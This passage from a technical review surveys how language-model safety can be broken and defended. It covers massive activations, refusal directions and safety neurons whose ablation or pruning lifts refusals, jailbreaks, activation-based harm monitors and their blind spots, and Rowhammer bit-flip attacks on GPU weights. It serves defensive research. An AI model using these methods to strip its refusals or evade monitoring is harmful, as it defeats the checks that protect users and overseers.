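One remedy is to give attention an explicit bias, an extra learned entry that belongs to no token and can absorb surplus attention weight. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes this design. GPT-2 models trained this way in the 2024 experiments did not develop massive activations. Adding only a dummy token at the start of the text did not prevent them.

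A gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so when a head has nothing useful to add, the gate can reduce its output without a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested gates in a 15-billion-parameter model. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. The model also improved, with perplexity falling from 6.03 to 5.76 and its MMLU score rising from 58.8% to 60.8%. The gates added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95.

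Sun and colleagues compared several designs by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch:

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each update | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, varying with the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
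| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions with long contexts | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Perplexity hardly changes, while the other two columns vary widely and often independently. Extra normalisation shrinks massive activations but leaves the sinks in place. Training only on long contexts produces fewer sinks but makes massive activations ten times larger. Sinks and massive activations usually appear together in standard models, but neither requires the other.

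The DynamicTanh result is less certain than the others. DynamicTanh limits each coordinate separately, so one large value cannot shrink the others. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that it made training unstable, and their best plain DynamicTanh model had a much higher error than the standard model. Sun and colleagues used a lower learning rate, which may explain why their version trained well.

Limiting gradients also separates massive activations from sinks. Chen and colleagues designed V-scale, which weakens the gradients that reach a sink token through the information attention heads take from it. In models with 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, V-scale shrank massive activations, but sinks remained. The same happened in a 0.3-billion-parameter control that changed only the gradients, not the forward calculation, which is good evidence that gradient pressure helps produce massive activations.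 The 1-billion-parameter V-scale model did about as well as the standard one on ordinary tests and better at finding one of several facts in a long text, but results on some harder retrieval tasks were mixed.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that, in a small pilot, a newer design called attention residuals cut the largest activations by 60% without reducing sinks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds that sink tokens coincide less reliably with the largest activations in newer models that mix two kinds of attention.

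### Whether developers could remove or keep the weak point

Developers training a new model can avoid massive activations with little or no measured loss of quality, and some already do. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found none in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned sinks built in, and no prominent ones in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses gates. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next was 38.5, compared with more than 1,000 in the older Qwen3-235B.

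Developers also have a commercial reason to make the change, because extreme values make models hard to compress. When Chen and colleagues stored activations with a coarse, fixed 8-bit scale, the standard model's ability to retrieve facts fell to nearly zero, while the V-scale model kept much of it. Massive activations will therefore probably become less common, which would limit their use as an off switch.

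Preventing massive activations may not remove the underlying weak point. In Llama-7B, losing the massive activation accounted for less than half of the damage from deleting the super weight. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next still have a few coordinates that are unusually large for nearly every token. Some remedies may only move the dependence to another parameter. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested a design that uses learned scaling factors. In a 24-billion-parameter model, it halved the largest activation, but one of the factors grew to about seven times its normal value. For an attacker with write access, that factor might be as good a target as a super weight. To settle this, researchers would have to delete the most important weights from gated models and see whether the models collapse.

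There are fewer options for existing models, because zeroing their massive activations breaks them. Shi and colleagues tried a milder change on Qwen3-4B, masking part of the input to attention. This weakened the sinks and slightly raised test scores without further training. They advise against removing sinks entirely.

A developer who wanted to keep the weak point could use a standard design and low weight decay, but would have little control over its location, which depends largely on the random seed. The developer would have to search for it after training, and anyone else with a copy of the weights could do the same.

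## Refusal that depends on a few neurons or directions

Deleting a super weight can ruin almost everything a language model does, but a model can also lose its refusals and keep its other abilities, because the two come from different stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including knowledge that could help someone do harm. In a much shorter second stage, called safety alignment, the model learns to decline some requests, but most of the harmful knowledge remains. If refusal depends on a few internal parts, a model that loses them will use that knowledge to answer harmful requests.

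Researchers look for both directions and neurons that refusal depends on. A refusal direction is more active when a model reads a harmful request than when it reads a harmless one, and ablating it stops the model from refusing. Safety neurons are those whose loss weakens refusal much more than it weakens other abilities.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Zachary Coalson and Sanghyun Hong ablated the refusal direction in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers to 1–2.5% of 200 harmful requests before ablation and 60–92% after. Coalson and Hong also zeroed safety neurons in four models. In three of them, the attack success rate reached at least 85% while accuracy on ordinary tests fell by less than 8%. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that suppressing one neuron was enough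 to bypass refusal in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

Ablation requires access to the model's internals, but ordinary users without that access can sometimes get a similar effect with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. Coalson and Hong measured the refusal direction under six kinds of jailbreak, and all six weakened it, by up to 83%. To test whether this was why the jailbreaks worked, they used a version of Gemma2-9B on which one jailbreak succeeded 82% of the time and weakened the refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored the direction while the model was writing, the success rate fell to zero, whereas adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80%.

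### Fail-open and fail-closed refusal

An electric lock fails open if it unlocks in a power cut and fails closed if it stays locked. Coalson and Hong apply these terms to refusal. A model is fail-open if losing part of its refusal mechanism makes it comply with harmful requests, and fail-closed if it still refuses. Their fail-closed is weaker than the lock's, because the model keeps refusing only while at least one route to refusal still works.

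The ablations show that removing one feature is often enough to stop a model refusing, even though earlier studies had found that refusal involves several. Suppose a model refuses when the features favouring refusal add up to at least 10. If three features contribute 8, 2 and 2, the model refuses, but losing the largest leaves only 4, so it complies. If each contributes 12, the features are redundant, because any one is enough for refusal and an attacker has to remove all three. The four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B are redundant in this way, since any one of them keeps the model writing.

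### Retraining while earlier directions are missing

To create redundancy, Coalson and Hong retrain a model in ten rounds. In each round they find the direction that refusal currently depends on most, remove it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. The training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(refusal token | request, directions removed) + λ × (change from the original model on harmless requests)

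The first term rewards the model for refusing when the directions are removed. The second discourages it from refusing everything. They set λ, which controls the balance between the two terms, to 1, and used 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless requests. The finished model runs with no directions removed.

Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models against six kinds of jailbreak and compared it with four other kinds of safety training. Augmented refusal training uses examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. CAT trains the model to withstand disturbances in the numbers that represent the input, and LAT does the same for later activations. DeepRefusal removes a single refusal direction at random places during training. The table gives averages over the five models.

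| Training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Alarming-sounding but harmless requests answered | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

Fail-closed training resists jailbreaks slightly better than LAT, but the difference is not statistically significant. Its advantage is clearer in ordinary use, although it still makes models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer program. This effect varies a lot between models. Llama2-7B's rate of answering these requests fell from 72% to 46%, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose slightly. The training data included 200 other requests from the same test set, which may have improved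 these results.

Three of the six attacks searched for prompts that worked against each defended model, while the other three did not adapt. Coalson and Hong also searched four of the defended models again for refusal directions and ablated the ones they found. The attack success rate averaged 2.5%, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for the rival methods.

Removing all ten of the directions from Llama3-8B's training at once raised the model's attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. The researchers trained a comparison model by removing only the newest direction in each round. Several of that model's directions could also trigger refusals by themselves, but removing all ten raised its attack success rate to 97%, so the additional refusal features had not provided redundancy.

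But ablating just one of the newly found directions in the fail-closed Llama3-8B raised the model's rate to 17%, far more than ablating the ten known directions together did. The remaining routes to refusal may therefore still share something that the training didn't remove.

Some jailbreaks still work too. When an attacker could write the first few words of the model's reply, the fail-closed Llama3-8B gave a harmful answer more than 80% of the time. On Gemma2-9B, a jailbreak that scrambles the request's word order succeeded 21.5% of the time. Attackers who could try up to 7,200 random variations of each request succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama2-7B and 12% to Gemma2-2B, down from 98% and 82%. Coalson and Hong did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, and these may refuse by a different mechanism.

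### Retraining while important neurons are masked

In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) spread refusal across neurons instead of directions, a method they call distributed safety alignment. They rank a model's feed-forward neurons by how much each supports refusal and keep the top 8,000 at zero throughout retraining. At each step, they also zero a random 15% of the remaining neurons, a technique called dropout, and scale up the rest to compensate. The model has to learn to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones with both sets of neurons zeroed. After retraining, they restore all the neurons.

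Masking stops the model from relying on its old safety neurons, and dropout discourages it from relying on a small new set. Suppose each neuron i adds an amount cᵢ to the model's tendency to refuse. If dropout zeroes each neuron with probability p, the variance of the total is

variance = p/(1 − p) × Σ cᵢ²

With p = 0.15, a single neuron contributing 10 gives a variance of about 17.6. If 100 neurons contribute 0.1 each, the total is still 10 but the variance is about 0.18. Training penalises requests on which refusal drops too low, so it favours spreading the contribution across many neurons, which reduces the variance.

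Xie and colleagues then attacked the retrained models. In their strongest pruning test, they located the safety neurons again in each model and zeroed about 3,700 of them, roughly 0.7% of the feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests that model answered after different kinds of training.

| Training | Intact model | Strongest pruning test | Refusal direction removed |
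|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14 | 279 | 299 |
| SN-Tune (adjusts only safety neurons) | 16 | 273 | 296 |
| RLHF-Safety (standard preference training) | 0 | 245 | 295 |
| SafeNeuron (freezes safety neurons so others must learn) | 0 | 183 | 295 |
| Distributed safety alignment | 0 | 9 | 289 |

Before pruning, three of the models refused every request, so an ordinary safety test could not have distinguished them. After pruning, one of them answered 9 requests and another answered 245. To find out whether refusal has redundancy, a developer has to damage the model and test it again.

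The last column shows that removing the refusal direction defeated distributed safety alignment almost as thoroughly as it defeated the original model. This is probably because thousands of neurons can write to the residual stream along the same direction. The model can lose many of them and still refuse, but removing the direction cancels all their contributions at once. In engineering terms, the direction is a common cause of failure. The result depends on the model. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, the same training reduced the number of harmful answers after direction removal from 133 to 17.

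The method held up better when Xie and colleagues kept finding and removing new safety neurons. After two more rounds, they had removed 10,191 neurons, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 39 of the 313 requests. In a separate test, they removed neurons until refusal had weakened by a set amount. This took removing 183 neurons from the original model and 8,004 from the retrained one.

The training produced most of the improvement even without the combination of masking and dropout. In the strongest pruning test, the full method cut harmful answers from 279 to 9, while versions that left out masking, dropout or both cut them to between 21 and 38.

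Ordinary performance hardly changed. The retrained Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than the original on science and mathematics questions and refused 4.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, up from 4.0%. These results depended on masking 8,000 neurons. With only 1,000 masked, the model gave no harmful answers in the pruning test but answered only 32.5% of harmless requests, so a low attack success rate can simply mean that a model refuses most requests.

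### When to mask the neurons

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) zero safety neurons gradually during retraining, starting with the most important, and restore them all at the end. They argue that zeroing them all at once leaves the model with too little safe behaviour to build on.

Their tests on Gemma-2-2B support this. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing the answers were. After a pruning attack, the original model scored 0.71. Retraining without masking lowered the score to 0.52, and masking random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Masking all the safety neurons from the start gave 0.38, and masking them gradually gave 0.23. Unlike in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, masking the right neurons accounts for much of the benefit.

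Gradual masking also protected models against removal of the refusal direction. With the direction removed, it lowered Gemma-2-2B's score from 0.80 to 0.08 and Llama-3-8B's from 0.75 to 0.05. Llama-3.2-3B improved less, from 0.57 to 0.30. That is the only model on which both gradual masking and distributed safety alignment were tested against direction removal, and distributed safety alignment appears to have done better, though the studies used different scoring. It is therefore too early to conclude that gradual masking solves the problem of the shared direction.

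Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared their method, gradual masking, with DeepRefusal and Circuit Breaker on Llama-3-8B. DeepRefusal resisted pruning and direction removal fairly well but refused 48% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, while gradual masking refused 1%. Circuit Breaker, which trains a model to divert internal states that lead to harmful answers, did slightly better than gradual masking on ordinary jailbreaks (16.1% succeeded, compared with 17.8%), but one pruning attack almost completely defeated it.

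The researchers also tested an attacker who triples the number of pruning rounds. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.11 to 0.25, still far below the original model's 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that methods for finding safety neurons miss some and wrongly include others. This limits their defence, and it also means that a model may survive a pruning attack only because the attacker pruned the wrong neurons.

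As a model learns to refuse in new ways, the original list of its safety neurons goes out of date. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies the neurons again every 200 training steps and masks the new set. On a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters, a neuron-pruning attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, 29% with a fixed list and 4% with an updated one. The defence reduced accuracy by between 1 and 7 percentage points on the tasks the researchers were also training their models to do.

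Gao and colleagues designed two attacks that assume the attacker knows how the defence works. One repeatedly removes newly important neurons, and the other searches for neurons that simple linear methods miss. They report that the defence withstood both. They also prove that the defence lowers an upper bound on attack success, but the proof assumes that an attacker exploits each safety neuron independently. That assumption would fail if many neurons shared a direction.

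### Safety neurons as an alarm

Refusal that depends on a few neurons is fragile, but this dependence can also help an operator. If those neurons respond strongly to harmful requests, software can monitor them to detect such requests. If they also cause refusals, software can activate them to trigger a refusal.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, do both without retraining the model. They select about 0.1% to 0.2% of its neurons that respond to harmful requests but not to ordinary tasks. A simple classifier reads these neurons after the model has processed a request. The software intervenes only if the request looks harmful, holding the neurons at their average level for harmful requests while the model writes its reply. This activates the refusal behaviour that the model learned in safety alignment.

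Zhao and colleagues tested four models against four kinds of jailbreak. Average attack success fell from 17–43% to at most 2.0%. The models refused 2.5% to 3.8% of ordinary requests, and their conversation scores fell by at most 5.3%. Generating replies took up to 15% longer.

An operator can also build the signal permanently into the weights. The neuron's activation is normally w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Setting w to zero and b to the chosen level keeps the neuron at that level whatever the input. This needs no classifier and adds no delay, but it sends the harm signal on every request. With this change, Llama-3.1-8B's conversation score fell from 6.60 to 4.84. The model refused 31% of ordinary requests and answered the rest, so the signal makes refusal more likely but does not force it.

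Zhao and colleagues note that no prompt can suppress neurons while the software holds their activations fixed. But in the version with a classifier, the software does this only after the classifier flags the request, and the classifier relies on activations that the attacker's prompt influences. The researchers tested four standard jailbreaks and report no attack designed to fool the classifier. The low attack success rates may therefore not hold against someone who knows how the classifier works.

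Research on similar monitors gives reason for caution. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of reading harm from activations in 15 models, using reworded and disguised requests that differed from the training examples. For a fair comparison, it let each monitor flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refused.

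Monitors that read activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. But the monitors' readings closely followed each model's decision to refuse. Part of the gain came from replies that an automated check had counted as answers even though the model had hedged or refused in unusual words. Such a monitor may miss harmful requests when a jailbreak gets the model to comply, which is when the operator most needs it.

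Monitors that read activations at the end of the user's request depended much less on the model's decision, but they detected harm less well. In every model, a simple word-count classifier ranked requests by harmfulness better than Latent Guard, an existing monitor of this kind. Mishra and colleagues did not test Tripwire, whose neurons may provide a better signal, but their results suggest that an operator should compare any internal monitor with a simple text filter and with the model's own refusals.

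### Whether spreading refusal weakens the alarm

None of these studies tested Tripwire on a model retrained to spread refusal, but indirect evidence suggests that an alarm could still detect harmful requests. In the three fail-closed models that Coalson and Hong examined, seven or eight of the ten refusal directions remained measurably more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. But the last five directions in Llama3-8B would be of little use to an alarm. They showed almost no activity on any request, perhaps because the model had started to refuse in ways that a simple linear reading cannot detect. An operator would at least have to choose the neurons again after retraining, since Gao and colleagues found that the important ones change.

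Whether an alarm could still trigger refusals depends on how training spreads refusal across the network. If several routes can each cause a refusal, activating one is enough. Adding any one of three directions to the fail-closed Llama3-8B cut its compliance with harmless requests to below 10%. This redundancy makes refusal harder to switch off but leaves it easy to switch on, which may help explain why these models refuse more harmless requests. If thousands of neurons each make a small contribution instead, activating a few would have little effect, and the alarm would need to control many more.

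The choice also depends on who can access the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep outsiders away from the safety neurons and may gain more from monitoring them. An alarm does little to protect an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the monitoring software or undo an edit to its weights. Spreading refusal protects such a model better against pruning, but retraining can still remove its refusals, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude attackers who retrain the model.

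## Memory faults that flip one or a few bits

Unlike pruning safety neurons or removing a refusal direction, a memory fault doesn't require direct access to a model's internals. It changes one of the bits that store a running model's weights, while the program and the file on disk stay the same. The amount of damage depends mainly on which bit changes.

### How computers store a weight

Many language models use 16 bits for each weight. In the format called FP16, one bit gives the sign, five give an exponent and ten give a fraction:

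weight = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses a weight of 0.5 as an example. The weight's exponent bits are 01110, which is binary for 14, and its fraction is zero, so its value is 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight to 0.500488.

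BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It covers a much wider range of values, so a flip can change a weight even more. To save memory, operators often convert weights to 8-bit integers between −128 and 127 and multiply each integer by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 50 represents 0.5.

| Bit that flips | FP16 | BF16 | 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 |
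|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest bit | 0.500488 | 0.503906 | 0.51 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.78 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | (no exponent) |

The 8-bit format has no exponent, so a flip can change a weight by at most 128 times the scale. With a scale of 0.01, every possible value lies between −1.28 and 1.27.

### Removing a value and injecting one

Ablating a weight tests whether the model depends on it, whereas a flip can put a harmful value in its place. If an activation a multiplies a weight w, and a flip turns w into w′, the product changes as follows:

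change from ablation = −a × w

change from a flip = a × (w′ − w)

Suppose the activation is 1 and the weight is 0.01. Ablating the weight changes the sum by 0.01, which would hardly affect a large model. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight this small multiplies it by 65,536, so the sum changes by about 655. A model can therefore work well without a weight and still fail when that weight takes a wrong value.

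Redundancy helps less against this kind of fault, because a backup can replace a missing part but cannot cancel a huge number that a faulty weight has added to the residual stream.

Very large values are easy to spot. They often cause numerical errors that stop the program, and software can check whether each weight is within its layer's normal range. Smaller changes can pass this check. In FP16, one flipped exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.002 into about 0.5, a 256-fold increase that is still within range if the layer's weights run from −1 to 1.

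### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Rowhammer lets a program flip bits in memory it has no permission to change. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Each time a program accesses a row, the neighbouring rows can lose a little charge. The chip restores the charge in every row on a fixed schedule, about every 32 milliseconds or less in graphics memory. If a program accesses one row often enough between restorations, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Modern chips are designed to detect heavily used rows and restore their neighbours early, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around this.

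Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before anyone demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, the hardware that runs most AI models. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced eight bit flips in four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker needs no administrator rights but must run a program on the same card as the victim. The card's error correction must be off, and the victim's data must sit close to the attacker's in memory. The attack produced no flips on an A100 server card or an RTX 3080 laptop card.

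Lin and colleagues then used four of the flips against five image classifiers with FP16 weights. Each flip always hit the same position within a 16-bit number, but they shifted the model in memory at random, so the flip changed a different weight on each of 50 attempts. They reported the worst result.

Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, pushing weights far outside their normal range. They cut average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%, about chance level for the test's 1,000 categories. Eight attempts were usually enough to destroy almost all of a model's accuracy. The other two flips hit fraction bits, which left weights close to their original values, and average accuracy fell only from 71.26% to 71.24%.

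Because the altered weights were chosen at random, this is good evidence that a network can collapse without having any unusually important weight. Changing a few weights was enough because the harm came from their new values. The result may not carry over fully to language models, which Lin and colleagues did not attack in this experiment.

Three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in 2026. They used bit flips to gain control of the computer instead of damaging a model. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw*, cards with GDDR6X and GDDR7, newer types of memory than the A6000's GDDR6, seemed to be safe.

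All these attacks produced few flips, between 16 and 758 per gigabyte on the A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the figure to about 114,000 on the same card with error correction off. The RTX A5000 was the most vulnerable card tested, with about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, and the RTX A4000 and A4500 each had more than 70,000. The best-known attack on ordinary computer memory reached about 550,000.

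GPUThor also works from an ordinary program without administrator rights. It produced no flips on the A30 server card, the RTX 4090 or several newer workstation and data-centre cards. The researchers caution that a different attack pattern might succeed on these cards.

Lin and colleagues used GPUThor to crash the card or gain root access, meaning full administrative control of the host computer. They did not damage a model, but an attacker with root access could rewrite a model's weights in the ordinary way, without needing to know which single bit matters most.

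### Language models under simulated flips

*SBFA* tests much larger models, but its flips are simulated. Guo and colleagues used ordinary software to change bits in a copy of each model and measured the effect. This shows what a flip would do, but not whether an attacker could produce it. In real memory, an attacker would need a weak cell in exactly the right place that flips in the right direction. *SBFA* also assumes that the attacker has a full copy of the model to study beforehand.

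The study covers seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It is distinctive because every altered weight stays within the range of normal weights in its layer, so a simple range check would not detect the change. The table gives results on MMLU, a knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. The third column shows how many of about 100 candidate flips each pushed the BF16 model below that score on its own.

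| Model | BF16 accuracy before and after one flip | Single flips that were enough | Accuracy after attack on 8-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% → 0% | 53 | 0% after 1 flip |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 0% | 15 | 0% after 1 flip |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 0% | 8 | 0% after 1 flip |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 0% | 38 | 5% after 1 flip |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% → 0% | 52 | 0% after 1 flip |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% → 0% | 22 | 4% after 5 flips |
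| Qwen3-14B | 77% → 0% | 40 | 8% after 1 flip |

These are the best results from three runs, each scored on 100 questions, so they show what a well-chosen flip can do but are weak evidence about a typical one. The counts in the third column are lower limits because Guo and colleagues tested only a tiny fraction of the possible flips.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers helped a little. Across MMLU and a sentiment test, one flip in an 8-bit weight was still enough in 11 of 14 cases. But models converted to 8-bit form usually keep some small components in 16-bit form. When the researchers also targeted those components, one flip was enough in all 14 cases.

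Guo and colleagues required an exact match, so a score of zero may mean only that the model wrote no usable answer, as in the tests by Qin and colleagues. The same flips did less damage on ARC-Easy, the school science test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 79% to 32% and Qwen3-8B from 83% to 41%, both still above the 25% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both fell to zero. Removing super weights also left some models able to choose between answers but not to write them.

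### Whether the critical bits are concentrated

The critical bits identified in *SBFA* are spread more widely than super weights, but not evenly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many are in one down-projection near the start of the network. When Guo and colleagues excluded that component, they still found 18 single flips that made the model fail, mostly in another early down-projection. Gemma3-12B's critical bits cluster in a band of middle layers. Protecting one component would therefore leave other critical bits exposed, although protecting a few early layers might cover many of them in some models.

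Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in Llama-3.1-8B and saw almost no effect. Guo and colleagues found that the instruction-trained version of the same model fails after any one of 52 bit flips. This fits the idea that injecting a value is more dangerous than removing one, but it is not a controlled comparison, because the two experiments changed different weights. Guo and colleagues did not test whether zeroing the weights they flipped would also cause failure, so some of the flips may be harmful because the model already depends heavily on those weights.

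Flipping a weight's sign changes it by twice as much as zeroing it. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 500 sign flips left Qwen-1.8B with 94% accuracy on the sentiment test. In their own experiment, they reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with one flip, which they could choose from any bit position. The size of the change clearly matters, and the choice of weight probably does too.

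### Endless output and other failures

Some harmful flips prevent a model from ending its reply, rather than making it write nonsense. A language model normally finishes a reply by producing a special end token. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to four flips to make this token so unlikely that replies became endless in ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, a single flip made the replies to every test prompt run to the maximum length.

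At each step, the flips leave the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, so the text can stay fluent. Users get slow, overlong replies, and the operator pays for the extra computing. A malicious prompt can also make a model write too much, but the sender usually pays for that output, whereas a flip affects everyone who uses that copy of the model. Limiting reply length caps the cost but does not restore normal endings.

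Yan and colleagues assume that an attacker who shares a server with the model can use Rowhammer to make precise bit flips. They worked with quantised weights, which are stored in a coarse format, such as 8-bit integers, that limits how far a flip can move a value. In their early trials, flips in arbitrary places often caused invalid numbers after only a few changes, and others produced garbled symbols, so out-of-range values are a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

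Other attacks change what a model does while leaving it able to write. Flip-Agent changes both an AI agent's final answers and its use of software tools, so a user could receive a fluent but wrong answer. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson and colleagues got language models to comply with harmful requests by flipping at most 25 bits. Ablating safety neurons has a similar effect.

### Random faults in OPT-125M

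Bits also flip without an attacker, for instance when cosmic radiation hits a chip or its voltage is too low. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, simulated such faults in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. They gave each bit in the main weight tables a 0.03% chance of flipping and ran 500 trials. Perplexity rose above 100, their threshold for a catastrophic failure, in 26 trials (5.2%), and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

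OPT-125M has about 680 million bits in these tables, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 of them, and the 5.2% is therefore not the chance that one random flip breaks the model. Most trials still stayed close to normal perplexity, which shows how well the model tolerates ordinary errors.

Liu and Chen then took some of the failed trials apart and replayed the flips separately. They found single flips that could each cause a catastrophic failure alone. If one such flip caused every failure, the number of critical bits N follows from the failure rate:

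1 − e^(−0.0003 × N) = 0.052, so N ≈ 180

That would be about one bit in four million. The estimate is rough because Liu and Chen did not trace every failure, and several flips together may have caused some of them. But it explains how a model can survive hundreds of thousands of random flips in most trials and still have single points of failure.

The storage format kept every altered weight between −128 and 127 times its scale, so these failures did not require extremely large values. The critical flips that Liu and Chen traced all affected weights that multiply the same unusually large activation. That activation reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip that changes a weight by 1.28 shifts the output by 7.68 when the activation is 6, but by only 0.26 when it is 0.2.

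Concentration in the activations therefore still matters for this kind of failure, because activations amplify an error in any weight that multiplies them, even a weight the model could do without.

### Rotating the weights

Liu and Chen's defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads large activations over many coordinates without retraining the model. If X holds the activations and W the weights, a layer normally computes XW. The defence chooses a table Q that rotates the list of activations without changing its length, and computes

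XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where Qᵀ reverses the rotation. The two rotations cancel, so the output is the same, apart from small rounding errors when the computer converts the rotated weights back to 8 bits.

With two coordinates, one such rotation turns (6, 0) into (4.24, 4.24). Spreading the same activation evenly over all 768 coordinates of OPT-125M would reduce it to 6/√768, or about 0.22 in each. An error in one weight would then be multiplied by an activation of ordinary size. In practice, the method mixes the largest activations more thoroughly than the others to save computing time.

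None of the protected models that Liu and Chen tested collapsed in 1,000 trials with random faults. They also counted how many targeted flips each of eight models could take before perplexity passed 100, up to a limit of 100 flips. Their method did at least as well as every rival defence on all eight. An attacker who knows the rotation would need thousands of flips to recreate a known single-bit failure, because a change to one original weight corresponds to small changes in many rotated ones.

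Liu and Chen measured the cost for four models on an NVIDIA H200 card:

| Cost | Increase |
|---|---|
| Storage | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Time to process the prompt | 5.2% to 14.1% |
| Time to generate each token | 0.5% to 9.8% |

The defence covers only the 8-bit weights in the model's main tables, not the token embeddings, normalisation weights or scales. One wrong scale alters every weight that shares it. Liu and Chen also assume that an attacker cannot alter the defence's own data. Rotation would probably do little for a 16-bit model when a top exponent bit flips, because a weight of 32,768 multiplied by an activation of 0.22 still adds more than 7,000 to the output.

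### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair faults. The RTX A6000 appears to add one byte for every 16 bytes of data, a group that can hold eight 16-bit weights. It can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. If three or more flip, it may "repair" the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that, after *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA advised owners of many workstation and data-centre cards to make sure that error correction was on. It is often off by default on cards with GDDR6 memory. In their 2025 tests on the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that switching it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. The extra bits also take up about 6% of the card's memory.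 An operator worried about sabotage had good reason to accept these modest losses, because error correction stopped all the attacks known at the time.

Lin and colleagues ran GPUThor on four cards with error correction off and recorded roughly 190,000 bit flips. Two flips fell in the same 16-byte group in 387 cases, and three flips did in two cases. Error correction would have repaired more than 99% of the flips, but GPUThor produces so many that the few it can't repair still matter.

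About once an hour, the A6000 had an error that it could not repair even with error correction on. The card then stops all its programs and needs a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud data centre. This disrupts the operator's other customers, but is safer than letting a model continue with altered weights. The tests produced 94 detectable errors and one silent error. An attacker could gain root access with either kind, but with a detectable error had only a few milliseconds before the card stopped.

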